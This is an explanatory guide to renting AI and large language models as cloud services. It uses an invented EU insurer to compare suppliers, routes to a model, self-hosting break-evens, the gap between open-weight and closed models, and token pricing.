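# AI as a Service and LLM as a Service: how organisations rent AI models from the cloud

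## What an organisation buys when it rents AI

AI as a service (AIaaS) is the sale of artificial intelligence over the internet, on demand and usually priced by the amount of use. The customer, the organisation that buys and uses the service, owns neither the model nor the machines that run it. It sends data to the service and gets back a result, such as the transcript of a phone call or a draft letter. Most businesses that buy AI buy at least part of it in this form. *AI-as-a-service* (2026), a guide for buyers from the law firm RPC, says this is because many AI tools are prohibitively expensive to build from scratch.

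An invented regional insurer in the European Union has 300 staff and no machine-learning team. It handles 20,000 claims files a month and wants a short summary at the top of each. A file runs to about 4,000 tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write. A summary runs to about 500. That makes 80 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens a month. Some of the files contain health data, such as hospital letters or a doctor's opinion on an injury. Many organisations that rent AI are in much the same position, with a routine office task, a lot of documents, and no staff who could build a model.

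### The layers of AI as a service

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Service*, Lins, Pandl and colleagues (2021) defined AIaaS as cloud-based systems that offer organisations and individuals on-demand services to deploy, develop, train and manage AI models. The definition covers finished applications as well as the tools and hardware that other firms use to build them. They sort these into three layers that mirror the usual layers of cloud computing.

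AI software services are ready-to-use applications and building blocks. One such application is Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. A bare language model that a customer's software calls over the network is a building block.

AI developer services are tools for people who write AI software. Some of these people build agents, which are programs in which a model works through a task in many steps. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, has a service in public preview called Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents for OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a way to build agents that maintain context across longer tasks.

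AI infrastructure services provide raw computing power and storage. CoreWeave, for example, rents out the graphics processors that run models. Some services use those in the layers beneath them, which Lins and colleagues noted leads to "entangled cloud supply chains".

The insurer is choosing from the software layer, where Lins and colleagues also distinguish machine learning as a service from inference as a service. With machine learning as a service, the customer brings its own data and the service guides it through training a model, from preparing the data and choosing a type of model to tuning and checking the result. With inference as a service, the customer only puts questions to a model that someone else has already trained. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. Inference as a service requires much less work from the customer but gives it much less control, since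 the customer sees little beyond the inputs and outputs.

All the layers share four traits, according to Lins and colleagues. The most important is hidden complexity. The supplier (whoever sells the service) buys the hardware, installs the software, keeps both up to date and takes responsibility for running them. For a firm without specialists, this is most of the value. The hidden complexity also means that the insurer cannot find out whether the model's training data resembled its own claims files.

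In 2021, automation mostly meant that the service picked a suitable type of model for the customer's data, tuned its settings, chose the hardware and restarted crashed jobs. Customisability varied a great deal between products. BigML offered users a choice of four classifiers (models that sort cases into categories), while Microsoft's Azure ML Studio let them control nearly everything except the program code. Customers who rent a large language model today don't pick or tune a classifier, and they do most of their customising by writing instructions in ordinary prose.

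The last trait is a set of features that AIaaS inherits from cloud computing. Customers sign up without talking to a salesperson, share a pool of machines with other customers, and reach the service over a network. They use more or less of it as they need, and pay for their metered use. Lins and colleagues thought that metering would spare customers unexpected costs. Five years later, the law firm RPC lists unforeseen cost among the main risks because a customer new to the technology can hardly guess how much it will use, and experience seems to support RPC's view.

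### LLM as a service

A large language model (LLM) is trained on vast amounts of text and has billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, give the example of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, trained on 570 gigabytes of data. LLM as a service (LLMaaS) is the part of AIaaS that sells the use of LLMs that run on someone else's machines.

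*Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2023) uses the term in its title only for closed models. Customers reach these models through a web page or a programming interface and learn almost nothing about their architecture, training procedure or training data. The paper argues that closed access makes the models harder to evaluate, reproduce and trust, which is a scientific problem and also a practical one for anyone who has to test a model before buying.

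The narrow term leaves out too much for a buyer. Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone with the hardware can download and run these open-weight models. Many companies do so and sell access by the token. A customer that rents an open-weight model this way still sends its data to another company's computers, pays by use and depends on the host to keep the service up. It does have the advantage that other hosts can offer the same model. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a market report by a venture capital firm that has invested in the model developer Anthropic, open models account for 19% of business usage and only 4% of spending. Some of that usage may run on customers' own machines, but the rest is LLM as a service in every respect that matters to the insurer.

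### The path of one request

Suppliers differ slightly in how they process a claims file that the insurer sends. Microsoft documents the steps in some detail for Foundry, its service for selling models in the Azure cloud, and their order is typical.

1. The insurer's software takes the text of the file, adds an instruction (summarise this claim, give the date of the accident, list the sums claimed) and sends both to the supplier's API, the interface through which one program makes requests of another. A key sent along with the message identifies the insurer's account. If the insurer has connected a store of documents, the service can look up relevant passages and add them to the request.

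2. A filter checks the text for harmful content before the model answers. Microsoft runs this check in real time, with thresholds for how severe the content must be. campusGenAI, a platform that gives its users a menu of models from several suppliers, describes the same step for requests that it passes on to Azure. An insurer has a particular reason to test it: a file about an assault or a suicide attempt could conceivably trip a filter meant for something else.

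3. The service cuts the text into tokens, about 4,000 of them for a typical file. The count depends on language. La Malfa and colleagues report that charging by the token makes some languages up to fifteen times as expensive as English, so the insurer should count tokens in its own files and not rely on an English rule of thumb.

4. The model calculates how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one, and the service picks one. It adds this token to the text and repeats the calculation, some 500 times for a summary. Most services pick with a degree of chance, so the same file sent twice can produce two different summaries.

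5. A filter checks the answer.

6. The API returns the summary to the insurer's software, which puts it at the top of the file. The meter adds 4,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens to the bill.

The model keeps nothing from this exchange. Microsoft calls its hosted models stateless because they store no prompts or answers, and it does not use either to train the underlying models unless the customer permits it. The same model therefore processes the first and last files of the month, and the customer has to include the instructions in every request. However, some optional features of the surrounding service save conversation history, and abuse monitoring can set samples aside for review.

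If instructions and a few worked examples do not produce good enough summaries, the insurer can pay for fine-tuning, which is further training on examples from its own field. On Foundry, it would upload requests paired with good answers and get back a variant of the model that no other customer can use. Someone at the insurer would first have to write enough good summaries to train on.

### Four routes to a model

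The insurer can access much the same model in four ways, which differ in how much the insurer has to build, whom it pays and who runs the infrastructure.

| Route | What the insurer's staff or software would use | Whom the insurer pays | Who runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API | Software written for the insurer, which calls the model | The model developer | The model developer, on its own or rented machines |
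| A cloud platform | The same software, through a cloud account | The cloud platform | The platform or the model developer, depending on the model |
| An application with a model inside | A claims system with a summary function | The application vendor | Usually a platform or developer that the vendor has picked |
| A subscription per employee | A chat window or office program | The seller of the subscription | The seller or its subcontractors |

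The supply chain is shortest when the insurer uses the developer's own API. The insurer signs with the company that trained the model, and that company is responsible for the service. The model may still run on another company's computers, because developers rent much of their computing power. Developers and cloud providers are also entering each other's markets. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports figures from the analyst firm Synergy Research Group that now place Anthropic among the ten largest sellers of cloud infrastructure, with 2% of the market.

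A cloud platform is a company that runs its own or other developers' models in its data centres and sells access to them. Many customers already keep their data with one and have committed to spending a certain amount there each year. This is why OpenAI agreed in October 2026 to sell through Google, a direct competitor. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* that Google's customers can pay for OpenAI's models out of their existing spending commitments and don't need a separate relationship with OpenAI.

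Which company handles the insurer's claims files depends on the model, even within one platform. Microsoft hosts the OpenAI models it sells on Foundry as "Azure Direct Models", and requests to them do not reach OpenAI. It also hosts models from other developers in its catalogue. In both cases, Microsoft is the data processor, the company that handles personal data on the customer's behalf.

Anthropic's model Claude works differently, though it appears on the same Azure bill. The customer can choose a version "hosted on Azure", which runs on Azure's machines, or one that runs on Anthropic's, but Anthropic sells and operates both, Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports. According to Microsoft, Anthropic is also the data processor and promises the level of service.

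This matters in practice for an EU insurer. In July 2026, InfoQ (2026) found that Foundry offered no European data zone for Claude, which is a setting that keeps processing inside the EU. Customers could choose only between processing in the United States and processing anywhere in the world. InfoQ also quotes a practitioner on Reddit whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids Anthropic's models on Foundry for this reason. One anonymous post is weak evidence about banks in general, but an insurer that holds hospital letters could easily adopt the same rule.

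AWS has built a stricter separation into Amazon Bedrock, its service for renting models. According to AWS's *Data protection*, after a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software into accounts that only AWS's own team controls, and the developer has no access to those accounts or to customers' requests. For certain models, however, AWS requires customers to accept a setting that lets it keep their requests and answers and share them with the developer, so a buyer has to check which terms apply to a particular model.

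That exception matters more on the third route, where the insurer buys an application with the model built in. *AWS Bedrock*, a page in which the software vendor Naviga explains its AI features to customers, shows the chain of suppliers. The customer signs with Naviga, Naviga rents from AWS, and AWS gets the models from their developers. Naviga passes on AWS's assurance that Bedrock does not share customers' prompts with third parties, but this holds only as long as Naviga uses models that do not need the sharing setting. The insurer's claims-software vendor would probably offer something similar. This route is the easiest for a firm with no developers, but it also lets the insurer see the least of what happens to its files.

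Subscriptions per employee can depend on just as long a chain of suppliers as the other options, even though the insurer only has to buy 300 licences before people can start typing. The chain can also change while the subscription runs. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, uses models from more than one developer. Microsoft has taken on Anthropic as a subprocessor, a subcontractor that handles customers' data under Microsoft's contract and oversight, and it switches Anthropic's models on by default for most customers. OpenAI has also been a subprocessor since June 2026. As a result, Berry (2026) points out in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot’s Risk Profile*, some Copilot requests can now run on machines operated by OpenAI, where the default had been Microsoft's own.

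A subscription also fits the insurer's task rather badly, because someone would have to open each of its 20,000 files a month, about 950 every working day, and ask for a summary. With an API, the insurer can have the files summarised automatically overnight. It would need only an ordinary programmer to connect the API to its claims system.

### From machine learning as a service to the present suppliers

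In the mid-2010s, vendors mostly sold machine learning as a service. Products such as Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning and BigML helped customers train modest models on their own data. Vendors also sold ready-made services for single tasks such as transcribing speech. OpenAI opened an API to GPT-3 in 2020, and one general model could then do many jobs that had each needed a separate model. La Malfa and colleagues trace the phrase "language model as a service" to a 2021 paper and its prominence to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. For some years after that, customers who wanted OpenAI's leading models from a large cloud platform went to Microsoft, until the two companies revised their partnership in 2026. AWS began selling the models that spring, and Fried notes that, with the Google agreement, OpenAI now reaches customers of all three major American clouds.

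Surveys disagree about which developer leads. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, compared with 40%, 27% and 21% a year earlier. Menlo's stake in Anthropic is a reason to treat its figures with care. Early in 2026, The Decoder reported on a survey of 100 executives at large companies by Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. That survey put OpenAI's share of spending on models at about 56%. Each investor's survey ranked a company it had invested in first, though both could be right because they measure somewhat different things at different times.

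Payment records help to show which company is ahead. Ramp, an American company that handles business spending, can see whom its customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, whose share had risen by about half in a month. Anthropic is therefore probably ahead, at least in the United States, but its lead is much smaller in customers than in money.

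The gap between customers and money arises because a few firms do most of the spending. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Firms in that top group typically spend $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spends $16.32. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. The league table is a poor guide for the insurer because it mostly shows which model programmers at technology companies prefer, and summarising a claims file is a much easier job than writing software.

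AWS leads the cloud platforms, with 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, followed by Microsoft with 19% and Google with 16%, according to Synergy figures reported by Haranas. These figures cover all cloud computing, not just AI. Each platform offers a wide choice of models. An AWS executive told Haranas (2026), in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*, that Bedrock carries more than a hundred. An insurer whose claims system already runs on one of the three platforms will probably find a capable model there, and can start by reviewing that platform's terms for the model it has in mind.

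## Deciding whether to rent, self-host or build

Instead of renting a model, the insurer could train its own or self-host, which means downloading an open-weight model and running it on hardware it owns or hires. At 20,000 files a month, neither option would come close to paying for itself. For larger firms they can, depending mostly on how much of the time the hardware is in use and what staff the firm has to employ to maintain it.

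### Why a shared machine is cheaper

A developer pays once to train a model and can spread the cost over all its customers. An insurer that trained a model only for its claims files would bear the whole cost itself. Self-hosting an open-weight model avoids the training cost, because the developer gives the trained model away. The insurer would still have to pay for inference, where a supplier has two advantages over a single customer.

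The first is batching. To generate a token, the processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes about as long for one request as for several dozen. A supplier therefore runs many customers' requests together, which makes each token cost much less but makes each customer wait a little longer.

The second is pooled demand. The insurer's staff work perhaps 40 of the week's 168 hours, and a machine bought for them would sit idle for most of the rest. A supplier has customers in different time zones with different busy seasons, so its machines get much more use.

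*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured how much the cost of a token depends on load. Patil ran three open-weight models on Nvidia H100 processors, a common type in data centres, which Microsoft's Azure cloud lists at $6.98 an hour each. The test sent between 1 and 200 requests a second, each with 512 tokens of input and 256 of output. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, were as follows.

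| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Typical wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

The costs follow from a short formula:

cost per million output tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × output tokens per second)

The number of tokens per second is the machine's maximum multiplied by its utilisation, the share of that maximum in use. Llama's maximum on one H100 was 6,238 tokens a second, which gives a cost of 31 cents per million tokens. At one request a second, the processor generated only about 255 tokens a second for the same hourly price, so each token cost 24 times as much. Across all the models, the cost at one request a second was 17.5 to 36.3 times the cost at full load. On an older processor, the A100, it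 was 7 to 11 times.

One request a second adds up to 2.6 million files a month. The insurer has one file every 131 seconds on average. If it hired an H100 for the whole month at Azure's list price, it would pay $5,095 for 10 million tokens of summaries, or about $510 per million.

### The break-even for the insurer

Suppose an API charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Reading a claims file costs 1.2 cents and summarising it costs 0.75 cents, so the insurer's 20,000 files a month cost $390. Renting a processor at $2.50 an hour costs $1,825 a month. The processor would be cheaper only if the insurer handled more than about 94,000 files a month, nearly five times its present number.

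Someone also has to install the model, update the software and restart it when it fails. If this costs $12,000 a month in staff time, a rough guess at the full cost of one engineer, the break-even rises to about 709,000 files.

Most of these figures are higher at current prices. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in October 2026, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, cost the same as GPT-6.1 Sol on the API of its Chinese developer, Moonshot, so an open-weight model is not necessarily cheap. The table also includes OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a budget model, at its January 2026 price of $0.25 for input and $2 for output.

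| Price basis | Insurer's monthly API bill | Monthly cost of one processor | Break-even without staff | Break-even with $12,000 of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative prices | $390 | $1,825 | 94,000 files | 709,000 files |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $520 | $5,095 | 196,000 files | 658,000 files |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $260 | $5,095 | 392,000 files | 1.3 million files |
| GPT-5 mini | $40 | $5,095 | 2.5 million files | 8.5 million files |

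According to Patil, reserved capacity and spot capacity (spare machines offered at a discount) cost 30% to 70% of the list price, so the illustrative $2.50 an hour is realistic, though near the bottom of that range. The staff cost is a bigger uncertainty. If the machine needed only a tenth of an engineer's time, the break-even against GPT-6.1 Sol would fall from 1.3 million files to about 484,000, which is still 24 times the insurer's volume.

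GPT-5 mini is probably the fairest comparison, because a single processor cannot run a leading model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report by 问舟 (2026) for a Chinese technology news site. Even when heavily compressed, the parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes. Each of Patil's H100s has 96 gigabytes of memory, so the insurer would need fifteen of them just to hold the model, for a total of about $76,000 a month.

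One graphics card running a smaller model can easily handle the insurer's load. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested small open-weight models on consumer graphics cards. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, twice the length of a claims file, a $2,000 RTX 5090 running Qwen3-8B wrote 411 tokens a second, equivalent to about 2,960 summaries an hour. At that rate, the card could process the insurer's monthly files in seven hours, and the 1.3 million files of the GPT-6.1 Sol break-even in about 440 of the month's 730 hours. The 8.5 million files of the GPT-5 mini break-even are about four times the card's monthly capacity, so they would require several cards, which would raise the break-even point further.

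The insurer could reduce the waste by renting an H100 processor for one hour each working night. The H100 and the RTX 5090 reached similar top speeds with models of this size and short prompts, so it is reasonable to assume that they would be about equally fast on this task. One hour would then be more than enough for the day's 950 files, and 21 nights would cost $147. That is less than the $260 for GPT-6.1 Sol but more than the $40 for GPT-5 mini, which Knoop and Holtmann consider closer in ability to models that fit on such a card. The insurer would also need someone to write and maintain the software that starts the machine, loads the model and checks in the morning that every file has a summary, and paying that person would cost more than the insurer could plausibly save on a $260 bill.

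### Why some studies find much quicker break-evens

Published studies often make self-hosting look much better than this. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) compared nine open-weight models with commercial APIs in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*. They found that a small model on one RTX 5090 pays for itself within 3 months. Medium-sized models on one or two A100 processors take between 2 and 34 months, and large ones between 4 months and nearly 6 years.

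Pan and colleagues assume that the machine runs at full capacity throughout working hours. They count the cost of processors and electricity but leave staff costs to future research. They also price two thirds of all tokens at the API's higher output rate, whereas only a ninth of the insurer's tokens are output.

These assumptions make a large difference. In the study, Qwen3-30B, a small model, breaks even against OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2.5 months, based on an API bill of about $800 a month. At the same GPT-5 prices, the insurer's files would cost $200 a month, so the card would take ten months to pay for itself even if labour were free. One day of an engineer's time each month, at about $570, would cost more than the card saves. Pan and colleagues also describe 50 million tokens a month as an extremely high volume, but the insurer's small bill covers 90 million.

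Knoop and Holtmann also count only hardware and electricity, but they show more clearly how much the break-even time depends on which API the hardware replaces. At 30 million tokens a day, an RTX 5090 graphics card pays for itself in 4 days against Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, and in 292 days against GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's cheapest at the time. The four-day figure is of little practical use, because a model that fits on the card is no substitute for Opus. At a million tokens a day, breaking even against GPT-5 nano takes 24 years. The insurer, at about 3 million tokens a day, would have paid $8 a month for GPT-5 nano, and the card would need more than 20 years to pay for itself.

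The same objection applies to part of Patil's work. Patil finds that the two models that fit on one H100 cost less than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 even at one request a second, provided that another user pays for the second processor in the Azure machine. But Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than Gemini or Claude. The comparison also favours self-hosting because, as Patil notes, it uses list prices and ignores the discounts that suppliers give for overnight processing and repeated text. Patil's measurements of how load affects cost are much sounder than the comparison with APIs, because they do not depend on which models are equally good.

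### Staff, speed and the strongest models

Apart from cost, many firms rent because they have no one to run a model. Knoop and Holtmann tested 79 configurations, and for each pairing of model and card they had to find a compression format that made the model fit in the card's memory without losing too much accuracy. In one of their tests, adding a second RTX 5090 cut output from 1,683 to 1,492 tokens a second and made users wait nearly four times as long for the first token, because the two cards spent so much time exchanging data. A firm without specialists could easily buy the second card and never learn why the system had slowed down.

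Knoop and Holtmann also cite 67% growth in AI adoption among EU businesses in 2024. Probably few of the new adopters hired machine-learning engineers first. Trusov, Hwang and colleagues (2025), whose advice in *A Strategic Decision Framework for Enterprise LLM Adoption* draws on interviews, conclude that bought services are faster to set up and require less expertise, but can cost more than a firm's own system in the long run.

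Surveys of large companies suggest that even firms that could afford the staff mostly rent. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) collects several of these surveys. Andreessen Horowitz's January 2026 survey of 100 executives found that 81% of their companies used three or more model families, up from 68% a year earlier. Menlo Ventures surveyed about 500 American decision-makers and estimated that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including $19 billion on finished applications. Both firms invest in model developers, so neither would gain from finding that customers were leaving for self-hosting. Better evidence comes from what companies have built. JPMorgan could surely afford to train a model, but it instead built a portal through which more than 200,000 employees use other companies' models.

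A firm that rents can also move to a better model without buying anything. According to the Menlo figures in Costa's paper, 66% of teams upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier within a year, and only 11% changed supplier. If a firm self-hosts, the next model may not fit on its machines. In 2025, Pan and colleagues specified sixteen A100 processors, at $240,000, for Kimi-K2, then one of the strongest open-weight models. Those processors have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is too little for Kimi K3.1 Pro even in compressed form. Self-hosting firms also cannot run the leading closed models, whatever hardware they buy.

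### When self-hosting or building makes sense

Self-hosting makes financial sense when the workload is large and steady. Airbnb uses a customised version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, to summarise about 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The task is nearly the same as the insurer's, but the volume is 375 times as large. If Airbnb's cases were as long as the insurer's files, GPT-6.1 Sol would cost it almost $100,000 a month, enough to pay for processors and several engineers. Even GPT-5 mini would cost $15,000 a month.

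Confidentiality can justify self-hosting at a much lower volume. The insurer's files include hospital letters, which no supplier would receive if the model ran on the insurer's own hardware. (A rented processor gives less protection, because the files still pass through another company's data centre.) The hardware is affordable, since a $2,000 card in an ordinary server could handle the load. But the insurer would be paying perhaps $12,000 a month for privacy while saving $260 on its API bill. It would also have to secure the machine, and a firm with no specialists may do that worse than a large cloud company. Pan and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive work on local machines and sending the rest to an API, but a firm of 300 people would then have to run two systems and sort the files correctly between them.

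Self-hosting also lets a firm control which version of a model it uses. A downloaded model stays the same until the firm replaces it, and nobody can withdraw it. This matters most to firms that must repeat an expensive approval whenever a model changes, and less to a firm that can recheck a few hundred summaries in a week.

Few firms outside the technology industry build their own model. Of the twelve large organisations in Costa's table of deployments, only the retailer Walmart is listed with an in-house model, Wallaby. Trusov and colleagues consider training from scratch unfeasible for most organisations and recommend adapting an existing model, for which 1,000 to 80,000 good examples can be enough. Airbnb did much the same when it customised Qwen. To justify building a model, the insurer would need a task at which general models fail even after adaptation, and summarising claims is unlikely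 to be one.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A firm that self-hosts gives up some capability, though less than it did a few years ago. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, compared models on four tests and found that Llama 2, the leading open-weight model of 2023, scored little more than half as high as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, an open-weight model from DeepSeek had matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May.

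*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the current gap between open-weight and closed models in days. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on a general index and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

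The gap is wider on some tests. In October 2026, Barry found a lag of more than half a year in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret ones. Public questions can end up in training data, so headline scores probably overstate the abilities of open-weight models somewhat. A ranking based on real users' sessions is also less favourable to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 问舟 reports came first among open-weight models but only thirteenth overall.

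For claims summaries, a lag of three or even ten months hardly matters, because the best models of early 2026 could already summarise a file. The gap between the leading open-weight models and the small ones that the insurer could run itself matters more. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, Pan and colleagues list 80.5% for Qwen3-30B and 87.1% for GPT-5. Knoop and Holtmann found that compressing small models to fit on consumer graphics cards lowered their scores on similar exams by another 2 to 4 percentage points. These losses are modest, but exam scores do not measure how often a small model will get the date of an accident wrong, so the insurer would have to test that on its own files.

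### Why firms choose Chinese open-weight models

Some firms have decided that the gap is acceptable. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (November 2026) attributes the spread of Chinese open-weight models among American companies to low cost, the freedom to customise them, and performance close to that of the best closed models. It also found that American developers offered nothing competitive at the price.

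Executives gave similar reasons in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The head of the software company Kong called flagship models "too expensive", and Mozilla's technology chief said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, which would include claims summaries. But a firm can get most of these savings by renting an open-weight model instead of hosting one itself.

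The two House committee chairmen, both Republicans, regard US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models as a danger. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reports that they compare it to the case of Huawei and ZTE, Chinese telecoms companies whose equipment became embedded in American networks. They warn that removing the models later would likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions. The investigators drew on hearings, classified briefings and accounts from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

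The report is convincing on why companies use the models, because the companies told the investigators their reasons. The comparison with Huawei is weaker, because a firm can replace a model without removing physical equipment. It still has some basis, since replacing a model can take time. According to IANS, DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. The committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of user data reaching China. They also worry that the models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, and European buyers have the same reason for concern. The finding that America lacks an alternative may already be out of date, because Amazon released Ergo's parameters eleven days after the report.

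### Choosing between the options

The table shows when each option makes sense. A firm whose files are so sensitive that they may not leave the building has to self-host, whatever its volume or skills. Any other firm should probably rent unless it has both the volume and the skills to justify self-hosting or building. The volumes in the table assume the 2026 prices above and files as long as the insurer's.

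| | Rent a closed model | Rent an open-weight model from a host | Self-host | Build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Below roughly a million files a month, or irregular demand | The same, especially for routine work where a cheaper model will do | Several million files a month, spread over day and night | Enough work to repay a training project over several years |
| Sensitivity | The supplier's terms meet the firm's legal duties | The same, but the firm wants more choice of host or country | Law, clients or the firm's own rules keep files on its machines | The training data must also stay inside the firm |
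| Skill | One programmer to connect the API | One programmer who can also compare hosts | An engineer who can run models, and a substitute for absences | A machine-learning team |
| Required capability | The strongest models available | A model some months behind the strongest | A model that fits the hardware and passes the firm's own tests | A task at which existing models fail even after fine-tuning |

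## Estimating and controlling the bill

The insurer's $260 a month for GPT-6.1 Sol covers only the tokens in its claims files and summaries. The actual bill can range from half that to nearly triple, depending on the instructions sent with each file, how soon the answers are needed, and how much the model writes before it answers.

### What suppliers charge for

Most suppliers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, often five times as much, because the model has to generate output one token at a time. Paying by the token suits small or irregular workloads, since a month without requests costs nothing.

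The table lists prices per million tokens in October and November 2026, taken from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google's price page. It also gives the insurer's monthly bill for its files and summaries alone.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Insurer's bill | Insurer's bill with batch discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $1,040 | $520 |
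| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $1,040 | $520 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $260 | $130 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $260 | $130 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 | $98 | $49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $0.03 | $2.50 | $49 | $25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $13 | $7 |

Some of these prices are temporary. Gemini 3.8 Flash will cost twice as much from January 1, 2027. According to *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Morph, Google's flagship Gemini 4 Argon was due to double in price on December 1. Buyers comparing suppliers now should use the January prices.

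Cached input is text that the supplier has already processed for an earlier request and can reuse, such as a standard set of instructions. It costs between 2.5% and 10% of the normal input price. Storing the text costs extra. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to keep it for five minutes, or twice the input price for an hour. Even at the 10% rate, two requests within five minutes cost 1.35 times the input price for the repeated text, compared with 2 times without caching. But if the requests are more than five minutes apart, the text expires and the customer pays the surcharge each time without saving anything. Google also charges for storage by the hour. Its rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is $0.50 per million tokens per hour, so keeping a million-token library of policy documents in the cache would cost $365 a month, even if nobody used it.

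Batch jobs are requests that the supplier can process when it has capacity to spare. All three suppliers halve the price for them. OpenAI also takes 30% off some models if the customer can wait two hours, and 40% off if the customer can wait eight. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge double for fast mode, and OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for Ultrafast, rising to six times in March 2027. The insurer needs its summaries by morning, so it has no reason to pay for speed.

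Reserved capacity is a block of computing power that a customer pays for whether or not they use it. The large cloud platforms all sell it in some form. Suppose a block costs $6,000 a month and can process tokens that would cost $10,000 at metered prices. The customer saves money only if they use more than 60% of the block, so reserved capacity makes sense for large, steady workloads, much as self-hosting does. Reserved capacity can also guarantee a busy customer a certain speed.

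At $20 a month, seats (per-employee subscriptions) would cost the insurer $6,000 a month for its 300 staff. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, $20 would buy about 2,200 short exchanges through the API, or roughly 100 every working day. Few claims handlers would ask that many questions, so the API would usually cost less for them. Seats are still worth buying for varied office work, because they come with software that an API customer would have to write.

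Paying per seat does not always fix the cost, however. Costa notes that Claude Enterprise combines seats with metered tokens, and OpenAI now has token-based rates for ChatGPT Enterprise. Flat fees are also risky for suppliers. Microsoft's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, reportedly lost about $20 per user per month in its early days on a $10 subscription.

### The insurer's monthly bill

For a customer that pays by the token, the bill is:

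monthly bill = requests × (new input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000 + other fees

The other fees include cache storage, seats and tools. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both charge one cent for each web search the model makes, plus the price of the tokens the search returns.

Suppose the insurer uses GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, which cost the same, and puts 2,000 tokens of instructions and short examples in front of each file. Every month, the model reads 80 million tokens of files and 40 million tokens of instructions and examples, and writes 10 million tokens of summaries.

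| | Files | Instructions | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prices | $160 | $80 | $100 | $340 |
| With caching | $160 | $4 | $100 | $264 |
| With caching and batch | $80 | $2 | $50 | $132 |
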